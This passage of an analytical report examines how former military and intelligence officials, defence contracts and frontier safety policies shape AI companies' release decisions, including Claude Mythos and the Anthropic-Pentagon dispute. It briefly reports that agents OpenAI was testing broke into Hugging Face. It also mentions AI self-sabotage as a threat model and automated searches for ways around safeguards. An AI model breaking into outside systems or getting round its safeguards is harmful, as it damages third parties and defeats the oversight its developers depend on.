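The Army said the four would not work on projects that could benefit their companies financially and would not pass information to them. Those promises protect the Army from the companies, but Weil's case also raises the question of whether the Army could influence a company, because a chief product officer is directly involved in deciding what it launches. If an Army officer had asked him to release a feature sooner, it would have been hard to tell whether the officer was acting as a customer, a colleague or a superior. Nothing public suggests that this happened. The 120 hours of service a year also amount to only three working weeks, so most of his working time would still go to the company.

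### What former officials may not do

US law limits what people can do after government service, mainly through two provisions. Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code is a criminal statute that covers the whole executive branch. Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act applies only to senior people leaving the Defense Department. Their main restrictions are these:

- **For life.** Under section 207, former officials may not contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a personal and substantial part.
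- **For two years.** Section 207 extends this ban to specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year, even if they did not handle them personally.
- **For one year.** Senior officials may not contact their former department to influence it on any matter at all. For the most senior, such as cabinet members, the period is two years and covers more people.
- **For one or two years.** Section 1045 bans lobbying on Defense Department matters, for two years in the case of three- and four-star officers and for one year in the case of one- and two-star officers. Civilians of equivalent rank face the same limits.

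Section 207 mostly concerns contact with officials, so it allows a former general to tell a company's lobbyists whom to call and what to say. Section 1045 closes that gap by also covering such preparation when it supports lobbying. However, it names no penalty of its own, and it exempts some communications, such as those that a federal contract requires.

Neither provision stops anyone from taking a job. A separate procurement law comes closer. For one year, it bars officials who had certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor.

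The rules appear to allow much of Driscoll's work at OpenAI. For at least a year he may not try to influence his old department on the company's behalf, and if section 1045 treats an Army secretary as the equivalent of a senior general, which seems likely, he may not lobby on the department's business until September 2028. But his job mainly involves allies, and the rules, which limit contact with the American government, do not appear to prevent him from promoting OpenAI's models to the defence ministries of Britain or Ukraine. He may also share anything he knows about how armies work with OpenAI's staff, provided it isn't classified.

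Post-employment laws leave a much larger gap for release decisions. Congress wrote them to stop companies from using former officials to influence the government, and they do not cover former officials who use their standing to influence a company. If Nakasone argued in committee that OpenAI should hold back a model because a foreign intelligence service would exploit it, no post-employment rule would apply, whether his advice was excellent or self-serving.

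### What researchers have measured

Most research on this subject concerns chief executives, share prices and regulators, where researchers could study hundreds of similar cases with public records of the outcome.

In *Military CEOs* (2015), Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman studied the heads of large listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. The share who had served in the military fell from 59% to about 6%. Those who had served invested less, were up to 70% less likely to be involved in corporate fraud, and did better when their industry was in trouble. Cautious people might both enlist and manage cautiously, so they also used year of birth, because men who came of age during the Second World War or the Korean War were much more likely to serve, whatever their temperament. In *Drilled to Obey?* (2018), Irmela Koch-Bayram and Georg Wernicke likewise found less financial misconduct among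 chief executives with a military past.

The older study doesn't show that people with military backgrounds would release AI models more slowly. Building fewer factories is a different kind of caution from delaying a launch, and a company that delays may lose more money than one that doesn't. Most of the executives in the study had served for a few years when young, often because of the draft, while Nakasone had a 38-year career. He also has one seat on a board that listed eight directors in June 2026, so a study of chief executives, who run their companies every day, is weak evidence about someone in his position.

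In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser collected the company connections of every Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointee over six administrations and measured how share prices moved when appointments and hires were announced. Prices rose by more than the market when a company's executive went to the Pentagon, and also when a company hired a former official. Investors evidently expected both moves to be profitable, but we can't tell from share prices whether they expected better access, better advice or more defence business that the company was going to pursue anyway.

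*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The lobbyists still knew as much about Congress, which suggests that clients had been paying partly for their contacts. On this evidence, the value of Driscoll's contacts is uncertain. He left the Pentagon after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who presumably won't be eager to help him, but he is also a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance.

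The prospect of being hired can also affect officials before they leave government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. These patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

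If testers at CAISI or buyers at the Pentagon behave like patent examiners, the hope of a job at an AI company would make them more lenient towards AI companies. An official who hopes to work at OpenAI, for example, might be reluctant to delay its best model. The usual worry is the reverse, that security people push companies towards secrecy and military work. There is no evidence that such leniency has occurred, and more people observe a dangerous capability test than a patent application, but the possibility is a reason to examine officials' decisions before they change jobs as well as after.

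The closest thing to a favourable result comes from banking. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that measures of a financial firm's risk tended to fall after it hired someone from a regulator. This is consistent with former officials bringing useful skills, but firms that had already decided to become safer might equally have hired former regulators to help them.

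Nobody appears to have measured how hires from the military and intelligence services affect AI companies' release decisions. With perhaps half a dozen leading developers, there are few cases to study.

### Which came first, the plan or the person?

Selection is the main obstacle to drawing conclusions from these appointments. A company may hire a former general because it has already decided to do what the general would recommend.

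Suppose ten of twenty AI companies decide in January to pursue defence work. By June, eight of those ten have hired a former general, as has one of the other ten. By December, all ten companies pursuing defence work have released a government version of their model, and none of the others has. Someone who compared the companies by whether they had hired a general would find that eight of the nine with one (89%) had released a government version, against two of the eleven without (18%). The generals would seem to have made a large difference, even if they had no influence on the releases.

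The order of events at the real companies fits this pattern. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Lazzaro recounts that reports of its software projects for the Pentagon appeared a week later. Mulligan arrived in February and Nakasone in June, so neither could have caused the policy change from inside the company. Likewise, Anthropic built special Claude models for national security customers and agreed a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department before it announced its council.

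The hires could still have affected later decisions, though the appointments alone are not evidence that they did. A company that has decided to sell to the military still has to decide which uses to allow, which agencies to serve first and how permissive to make the agencies' version of the model. People who know the customer could change any of those choices.

To test whether directors with security backgrounds change decisions, researchers would need board changes that the company did not choose. If such a director left because of illness, researchers could compare the company's next few releases with its earlier ones and with those of a competitor whose board had stayed the same, though one such case would prove little. A launch plan written before the director spoke, as in the invented case of Larch, would be stronger evidence than any number of career histories.

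### Two readings of Nakasone's appointment

OpenAI (2024) explained the appointment as a security measure, and its announcement mentions the supercomputers that train its models, its customers' data and the model weights. The company expected increasingly sophisticated attacks, and few people know more about how foreign states break into networks than a former head of the NSA. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, OpenAI would lose control of its release before deciding whether to release it.

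Critics saw the appointment as an attempt to get defence business, or something worse. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products again (Roytburg, 2024) and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth." Stavroula Pabst, writing for Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, pointed out that OpenAI had just dropped its military ban and that US military and intelligence contracts with large technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. Pabst expected the appointment to make military uses of AI seem normal and doubted that OpenAI's rule against using its products for surveillance would hold.

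As a four-star general who retired in February 2024, Nakasone could not legally lobby on Defense Department business until February 2026, and OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract in mid-2025. This counts against the simplest version of the access reading, in which he lobbied for the contract. Anthropic, Google and xAI got contracts with the same $200 million ceiling about a month later with no former NSA director on their boards, so having one was clearly not a requirement. His name may still have reassured officials, which is legal and would leave no record.

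The explanation that OpenAI wanted protection from state hackers also has a weakness. The company was already consulting Joyce, who had run cybersecurity at the NSA, so it did not need to give anyone a board seat to learn how such hackers work. The seat added a vote and a public signal that the company took the threat seriously. That signal might have been aimed at customers, Congress or the employees who had recently quit over safety.

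Both readings can be partly true, because the same security improvements would protect the weights and help to win the contract. The Pentagon will not put a model on a classified network if it thinks the supplier's own network is badly compromised.

The readings differ more over releases. A director who cared mainly about theft and foreign misuse would probably oppose releasing model weights, while one who cared mainly about defence business would be more concerned with early government access. In August 2025, while Nakasone sat on its board and safety committee, OpenAI released two language models whose weights anyone could download, its first since 2019. It had delayed the launch in July to run more safety tests. Nakasone may have asked for that delay, opposed the release and lost, or judged that these models, which were less capable than OpenAI's best, were not worth protecting.

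## How do security judgements enter a company's own release decisions?

The extra safety tests that delayed OpenAI's downloadable models in 2025 are part of a process that the largest developers have set out in written policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was working on a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

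The three companies follow roughly the same steps. They decide which dangers to look for, test the model for them, compare the results with a capability threshold, choose safeguards, protect the weights, and send a recommendation to whoever approves the release. Security specialists can contribute at each step, and the written rules leave much to their judgement.

### Deciding what to look for

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with an AI model, and how. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by an AI system itself, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Weapons and intelligence specialists know what attackers can already do and where they get stuck. The threshold for new weapons, for example, depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred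 experts. Probably only people who have worked on or tracked weapons programmes can judge that with any confidence.

Hacking is not among the four, although Anthropic tests for it. When OpenAI updated its framework, it explained that it has a threshold for hacking but treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic. A danger with a threshold gets a fixed procedure, while the response to any other danger depends on somebody in the company raising it.

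Outsiders can help decide which security concerns get raised. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*).

### Tests, thresholds and the benefit of the doubt

Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% on such exercises in August 2025 and 76% that November. The company then began planning as though every new model might reach "High", the lower of its two thresholds.

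Security specialists write these tests, choose the tools and time the model gets, and decide whether a failure means the model can't do the task or the test was badly set up. The rules on testing have become looser. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Both changes may have improved the assessments, but they gave the assessors more discretion.

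A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's higher threshold for hacking, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and which count as well defended. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, called the "High" threshold for hacking vague and objected that a model could make human hackers far more dangerous long before it automated their work.

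On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on early test results and "expert assessments", but does not identify the experts. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but had not confirmed it. A company that required proof of danger might have left Astra at High, the level OpenAI had given an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

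The finding affected OpenAI's work well before any release. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI was reacting both to the experts' judgement about Astra and to an incident in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

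To deal with doubt, Google DeepMind's framework provides for early tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. This leaves time to prepare safeguards, but someone still has to choose how early the alert should come.

As models improve, they get nearly everything right on the existing tests, so the company has to rely more on opinion. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgements, such as reports from staff who had used the model. On Hickson's theory, this should give specialists more power, because colleagues can read a test score for themselves but can't easily replace an expert's opinion.

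Automation could have the opposite effect. In October 2026 Anthropic finished building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was to at least match the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal. Specialists who used to find these weaknesses by hand may now be easier to replace, much as preventive maintenance would have weakened the engineers in Crozier's tobacco factories.

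### Safeguards, weights and the recommendation

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold if the safeguards are good enough, so a dispute about danger often becomes a dispute about safeguards. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model. The company would also use the model less internally. The classifiers, programs that detect and block misuse, had not reached the standard Anthropic wanted for a more capable model. Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

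This is good evidence that a judgement about misuse changed a release date, but it does not show that former or serving officials were responsible. Johnson also reports that Amodei meant the pause to encourage other companies to call for a wider halt, so it had a political purpose as well as a technical one.

Security teams have the most obvious claim to expertise when it comes to protecting a model's weights. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends protection roughly equal to the fourth of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. This level should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states. But Anthropic also says in its policy that the right level depends on which attackers are plausible, and a former intelligence officer might well consider more attackers plausible than a product manager would.

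In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders generally. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It explained that the weapons threat it feared would come more from many people using an unguarded model than from an employee stealing the weights. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company can meet a security standard partly by narrowing it.

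The specialists' findings then go to company leaders as a recommendation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, which management can accept or reject. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it before it reaches the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy.

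Rivals' progress can also affect release decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if another laboratory had already released something similar. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Whoever estimates how far behind competitors are, including those in China, therefore has some influence over whether these clauses apply. Making such estimates is similar to ordinary intelligence work, so a company might reasonably give the task to former intelligence analysts.

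Anthropic's earlier, firmer policies tied each level of ability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the version adopted in February 2026 as a plan that rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. If Mowshowitz is right, the rules constrain assessors less, so it matters more who the assessors are.

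### A nuclear standard that Anthropic cannot fully check

Most of the knowledge behind these decisions is open to argument, but US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. A company that tests how much information about bomb design its model can produce might therefore create secrets it has no right to hold.

Anthropic sought help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. From 2024 the agency's specialists tested Claude models in a secure setting. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about reactors, medicine or policy, in a form they could share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations,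 and the agency reviewed the results. In August 2025 the company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said the classifier was already running on some Claude traffic.

Anthropic can check whether the classifier follows the list, but it cannot fully check whether the list is right, because the reasons for it are classified. The company is much more likely to discover that the list is too strict than that it is too lax. If the agency has included a term that every nuclear engineering student uses, students will complain and Anthropic can ask for a change. But if the agency has left out a question that would help someone build a bomb, nobody will complain, and Anthropic's staff would not recognise the question as dangerous.

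A serious omission from the agency's list would not lower the 96% figure, because the figure measures agreement with labels that came from that list. Staff with security clearances could help catch one, and so could a second group of government scientists who had not written the list. Anthropic's external reviewers could give only limited help, since the company's policy lets it redact their copies of its risk reports where the law forbids disclosure.

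The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the clearest documented case of serving security officials shaping a safeguard inside a commercial model. Their influence came mainly from knowledge that the company lacked, as Weber would have expected. There is no sign that the work changed a launch date. It began before Anthropic announced its advisory council, so the two former NNSA heads on the council don't account for how it started. None of this suggests that the NNSA got anything wrong or had any aim other than to stop people building bombs.

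### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company withholding a model for security reasons. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

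Over the next six weeks, Anthropic found that the model could discover unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them, mostly without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take complete control of a computer. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

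On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use it for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Besides Anthropic, the eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

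Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The same month, the US government suspended access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 6 October, after about six months of tightly closed access, Anthropic moved the partners into a larger scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The scheme includes the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had found to be at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

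Many outsiders thought Anthropic was right to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers. Willison accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long.

In a footnote to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic says that its scaling policy did not require the decision to withhold the model. The policy had no threshold for hacking, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low by its own measures. Anyone who read only the policy would have expected an ordinary launch, perhaps with better safeguards.

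It is much less clear who was behind the restriction. Anthropic's account of the release process describes roles but names no individuals. Subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. But this procedure is part of the policy, which didn't require the restriction, so it may not show who proposed Glasswing or who had to agree to it.

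Government bodies were among the outside testers, and Anthropic disclosed that it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. Officials therefore had an opportunity to influence the decision. The announcement does not reveal when the talks began, or whether any official asked for a restriction or suggested a partner. Anthropic also listed the US government among those it had worked with closely in the weeks before the June expansion. This makes it more plausible that officials influenced the choice of the second group of partners, but does not establish that they did.

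Applying the test from the Larch example would require a launch plan from before 24 February, the first written proposal to restrict the model, and a record of who objected. If Anthropic's own hacking researchers made the proposal before any official saw the model, this was influence by company security staff, whereas a proposal that followed a call from the NSA would suggest government influence.

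A shortage of chips could also have contributed, although a company seriously short of them would be less likely to give away $100 million of use. Commercial ties are another possible motive, since the partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. But those companies also make or run a large part of the world's software, so a serious defensive programme probably could not have left them out.

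### Restrictions at other companies

OpenAI also gives defenders special access, but through wider schemes, including Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. On 10 August 2026, three days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages. The timing fits a plan to strengthen defenders before a more dangerous model arrives, but the two announcements may have been scheduled independently.

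Security specialists' influence through Glasswing depended mostly on who got onto a short list, while their influence through these wider schemes, which are meant for thousands of people, depends more on who writes the entry conditions and decides what verified users may ask the model to do. Offering Daybreak to Ukraine, a country at war, is also a foreign policy choice, and people with government experience are likely to have strong views about it.

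Companies held models back long before they had so many security hires. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing plausibly, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also worked with outside researchers, including a centre for the study of terrorism that examined whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI therefore drew on some security expertise, but it got this from academics, after it had decided to delay the full release.

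Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, finds that the evidence of danger differed greatly between the two models. In 2019 OpenAI was being careful about GPT-2, which it did not understand, whereas Anthropic had a collection of working attacks. GPT-2 was also never completely closed, since anyone could download the small version from the first day. It is a useful precedent for releasing a model in stages, but a poor one for predicting what happens when tests have already shown the danger.

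Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). American defence staff had no evident part in the decision. Since a company can restrict a model's hacking ability without their involvement, a similar restriction at OpenAI or Anthropic is weak evidence that a former general asked for it.

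The case doesn't rule out every kind of government influence, because Chinese officials have their own worries about AI and their own ways of acting on them. The restriction also wasn't very severe. The new Kimi model lost nearly ten points but was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

Moonshot's choice of safeguard makes sense because it published the weights in November. Leaving something out of a model's training is one of the few protections that remain after people download the model, although users can add some of what is missing through further training. Anthropic did not release the weights of Mythos Preview, so it could leave the ability in place and restrict who used the model.

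### Have the companies lowered the standard of safety?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies' own definitions of danger are the problem. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. In their view, this lets companies sell general-purpose models for military use that would fail the tests applied to other defence equipment.

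They draw a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to develop modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He separated two tasks. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, and society then decides how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought it was a mark of an autocratic society for experts to take over the second task.

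AI thresholds, by contrast, describe what a model can do, such as replacing a rare weapons expert, and then call for a "strong argument" that the safeguards are adequate. They don't give an acceptable number of deaths or a probability. The company that wants to sell the model employs the people who estimate the risk, and it decides what risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West add that talk of an arms race with China makes lower standards look patriotic, even though unreliable models in military systems would give an adversary more to attack.

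The companies' best reply is that nobody yet knows how to do the calculation. A reactor has parts with known failure rates, while a new model may have abilities that its developers discover only after training. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. Anthropic goes further and accepts that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

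This reply explains why the numbers are missing, but it is a much less convincing reason to put such models into weapons or military planning. Engineers who can't estimate a failure rate normally keep the equipment out of places where failure kills people. A company could fairly answer that a model summarising documents for an analyst needs less assurance than one choosing targets. But the company would then have to judge each use separately, and thresholds based on a model's general abilities are of little help with that.

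The Mythos case supports only part of the critique. Anthropic was stricter than its own policy required, so the case does not support the charge of lowering standards to speed up adoption. It does support the other part, which Starr would have recognised, because a private company decided how much risk the world's computer users should bear and which fifty or so organisations should get protection first, and no elected body had to approve either choice.

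## How do defence contracts give officials a say over models and their limits?

A company that sells a model to the armed forces has to agree terms with the buyer, whereas Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself. Officials can use the negotiation to ask for different safeguards, for information, or for a model that refuses less often. Most of this normally stays secret, but some of it came out in 2026 because one negotiation ended in a public dispute and a news site sued for the documents.

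### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each over two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom of information lawsuit, and these show that the companies agreed to do much more than sell software (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

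The four companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the department. Officials may give a company test data for military uses and brief it on missions and threats. The stated purpose of these briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies tell officials how their models perform and what they expect later models to do, and comment on the department's plans for adopting AI.

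The words about release are the closest thing in the papers to a formal link between the Pentagon and a company's launch decisions, but they give officials no right to approve or delay anything. A briefing on a foreign state's hacking methods could still change what a company's staff consider dangerous, and a company without its own intelligence sources would find it hard to dispute the briefing. "Release" could mean either a public launch or the delivery of a tool to the military, and delivery seems at least as likely because the contracts are for military prototypes.

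The department also hoped for "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Presumably military users would try a prototype and report its shortcomings, and engineers would change it in response. Users can influence a model's behaviour this way without anyone negotiating a policy.

Under a clause on risk forecasting, the companies run exercises to predict the dangers of their next models, so that the models do not surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of "safety revisionism" and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far been light on evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. The exercises give the companies influence over officials, because a department that learns about AI risks mainly from its suppliers may end up asking for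 what they want to sell.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in a region, to help staff set up and use its system. These engineers would be among the first to hear complaints about the system refusing requests and to notice misuse.

The government redacted the descriptions of products and services that it later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, where one would expect to learn who can inspect the model or switch it off. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

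Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts some doubt on the limits the companies have announced. The unredacted pages show engineers and officials working closely together, but they don't show a company giving up a limit as a result.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

P00003, one of the released documents, is an updated version of OpenAI's contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in this document the Pentagon sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides, shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.

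OpenAI and the department both say that the government released a draft by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the department had proposed the wording but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. The reversal looks bad for the department, though the lawyer may have relied on the same wrongly filed document. A signed copy with the relevant passage unredacted would settle the matter.

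By OpenAI's own account, officials asked it to change how often its model refuses, but the attempt failed. No such attempt to exert influence is documented for Nakasone. Evans denied only that OpenAI had agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusals, which does not show how often the military's version refuses in practice.

Armed forces have ordinary reasons to want models that refuse fewer requests. A model trained for the public might decline to summarise a report on roadside bombs, which is routine work for a military analyst. The dispute is over who decides which refusals to remove.

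### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, instead of a higher one specific to AI.

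Hegseth was objecting to use restrictions, which limit what the customer may do. Refusals happen inside the software, so a model can still refuse some requests even when the contract permits every lawful use. OpenAI's later agreement depended on this difference.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic had more to lose from the new rule than any other supplier. It had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and its contracts had never allowed two uses, as Amodei (2026) explained on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

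One was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that "lawful" was too weak a limit because the law had not caught up. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable for these weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, but he did not rule the weapons out permanently. Anthropic had offered to do joint research on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

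The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reconstructs the talks from reports in the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*. Hegseth summoned Amodei on 24 February and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it complied by 5:01 p.m. that Friday, the 27th. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced the company to cooperate, but later dropped that threat.

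The two threats are easier to reconcile than Amodei suggested when he called them contradictory. One treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential, but a buyer can distrust a supplier because it badly needs the supplier's product.

On the Friday morning, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon would remove phrases such as "as appropriate" that had weakened its promises in earlier drafts. By the afternoon, one main obstacle remained. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, wanted permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in exchange for a binding promise not to collect or process the commercial data, but the Pentagon refused.

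The two sides had also discussed keeping the model on cloud computers instead of installing it in weapons. Anthropic decided that this would not solve the problem, because a drone can connect to a distant data centre, where the model could still make the decision to attack.

At 3:47 p.m., Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and at 5:14 p.m. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that Hegseth allowed six months for a handover and barred military contractors and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

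The formal letter of 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and that the statute required the least restrictive measure that would work. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

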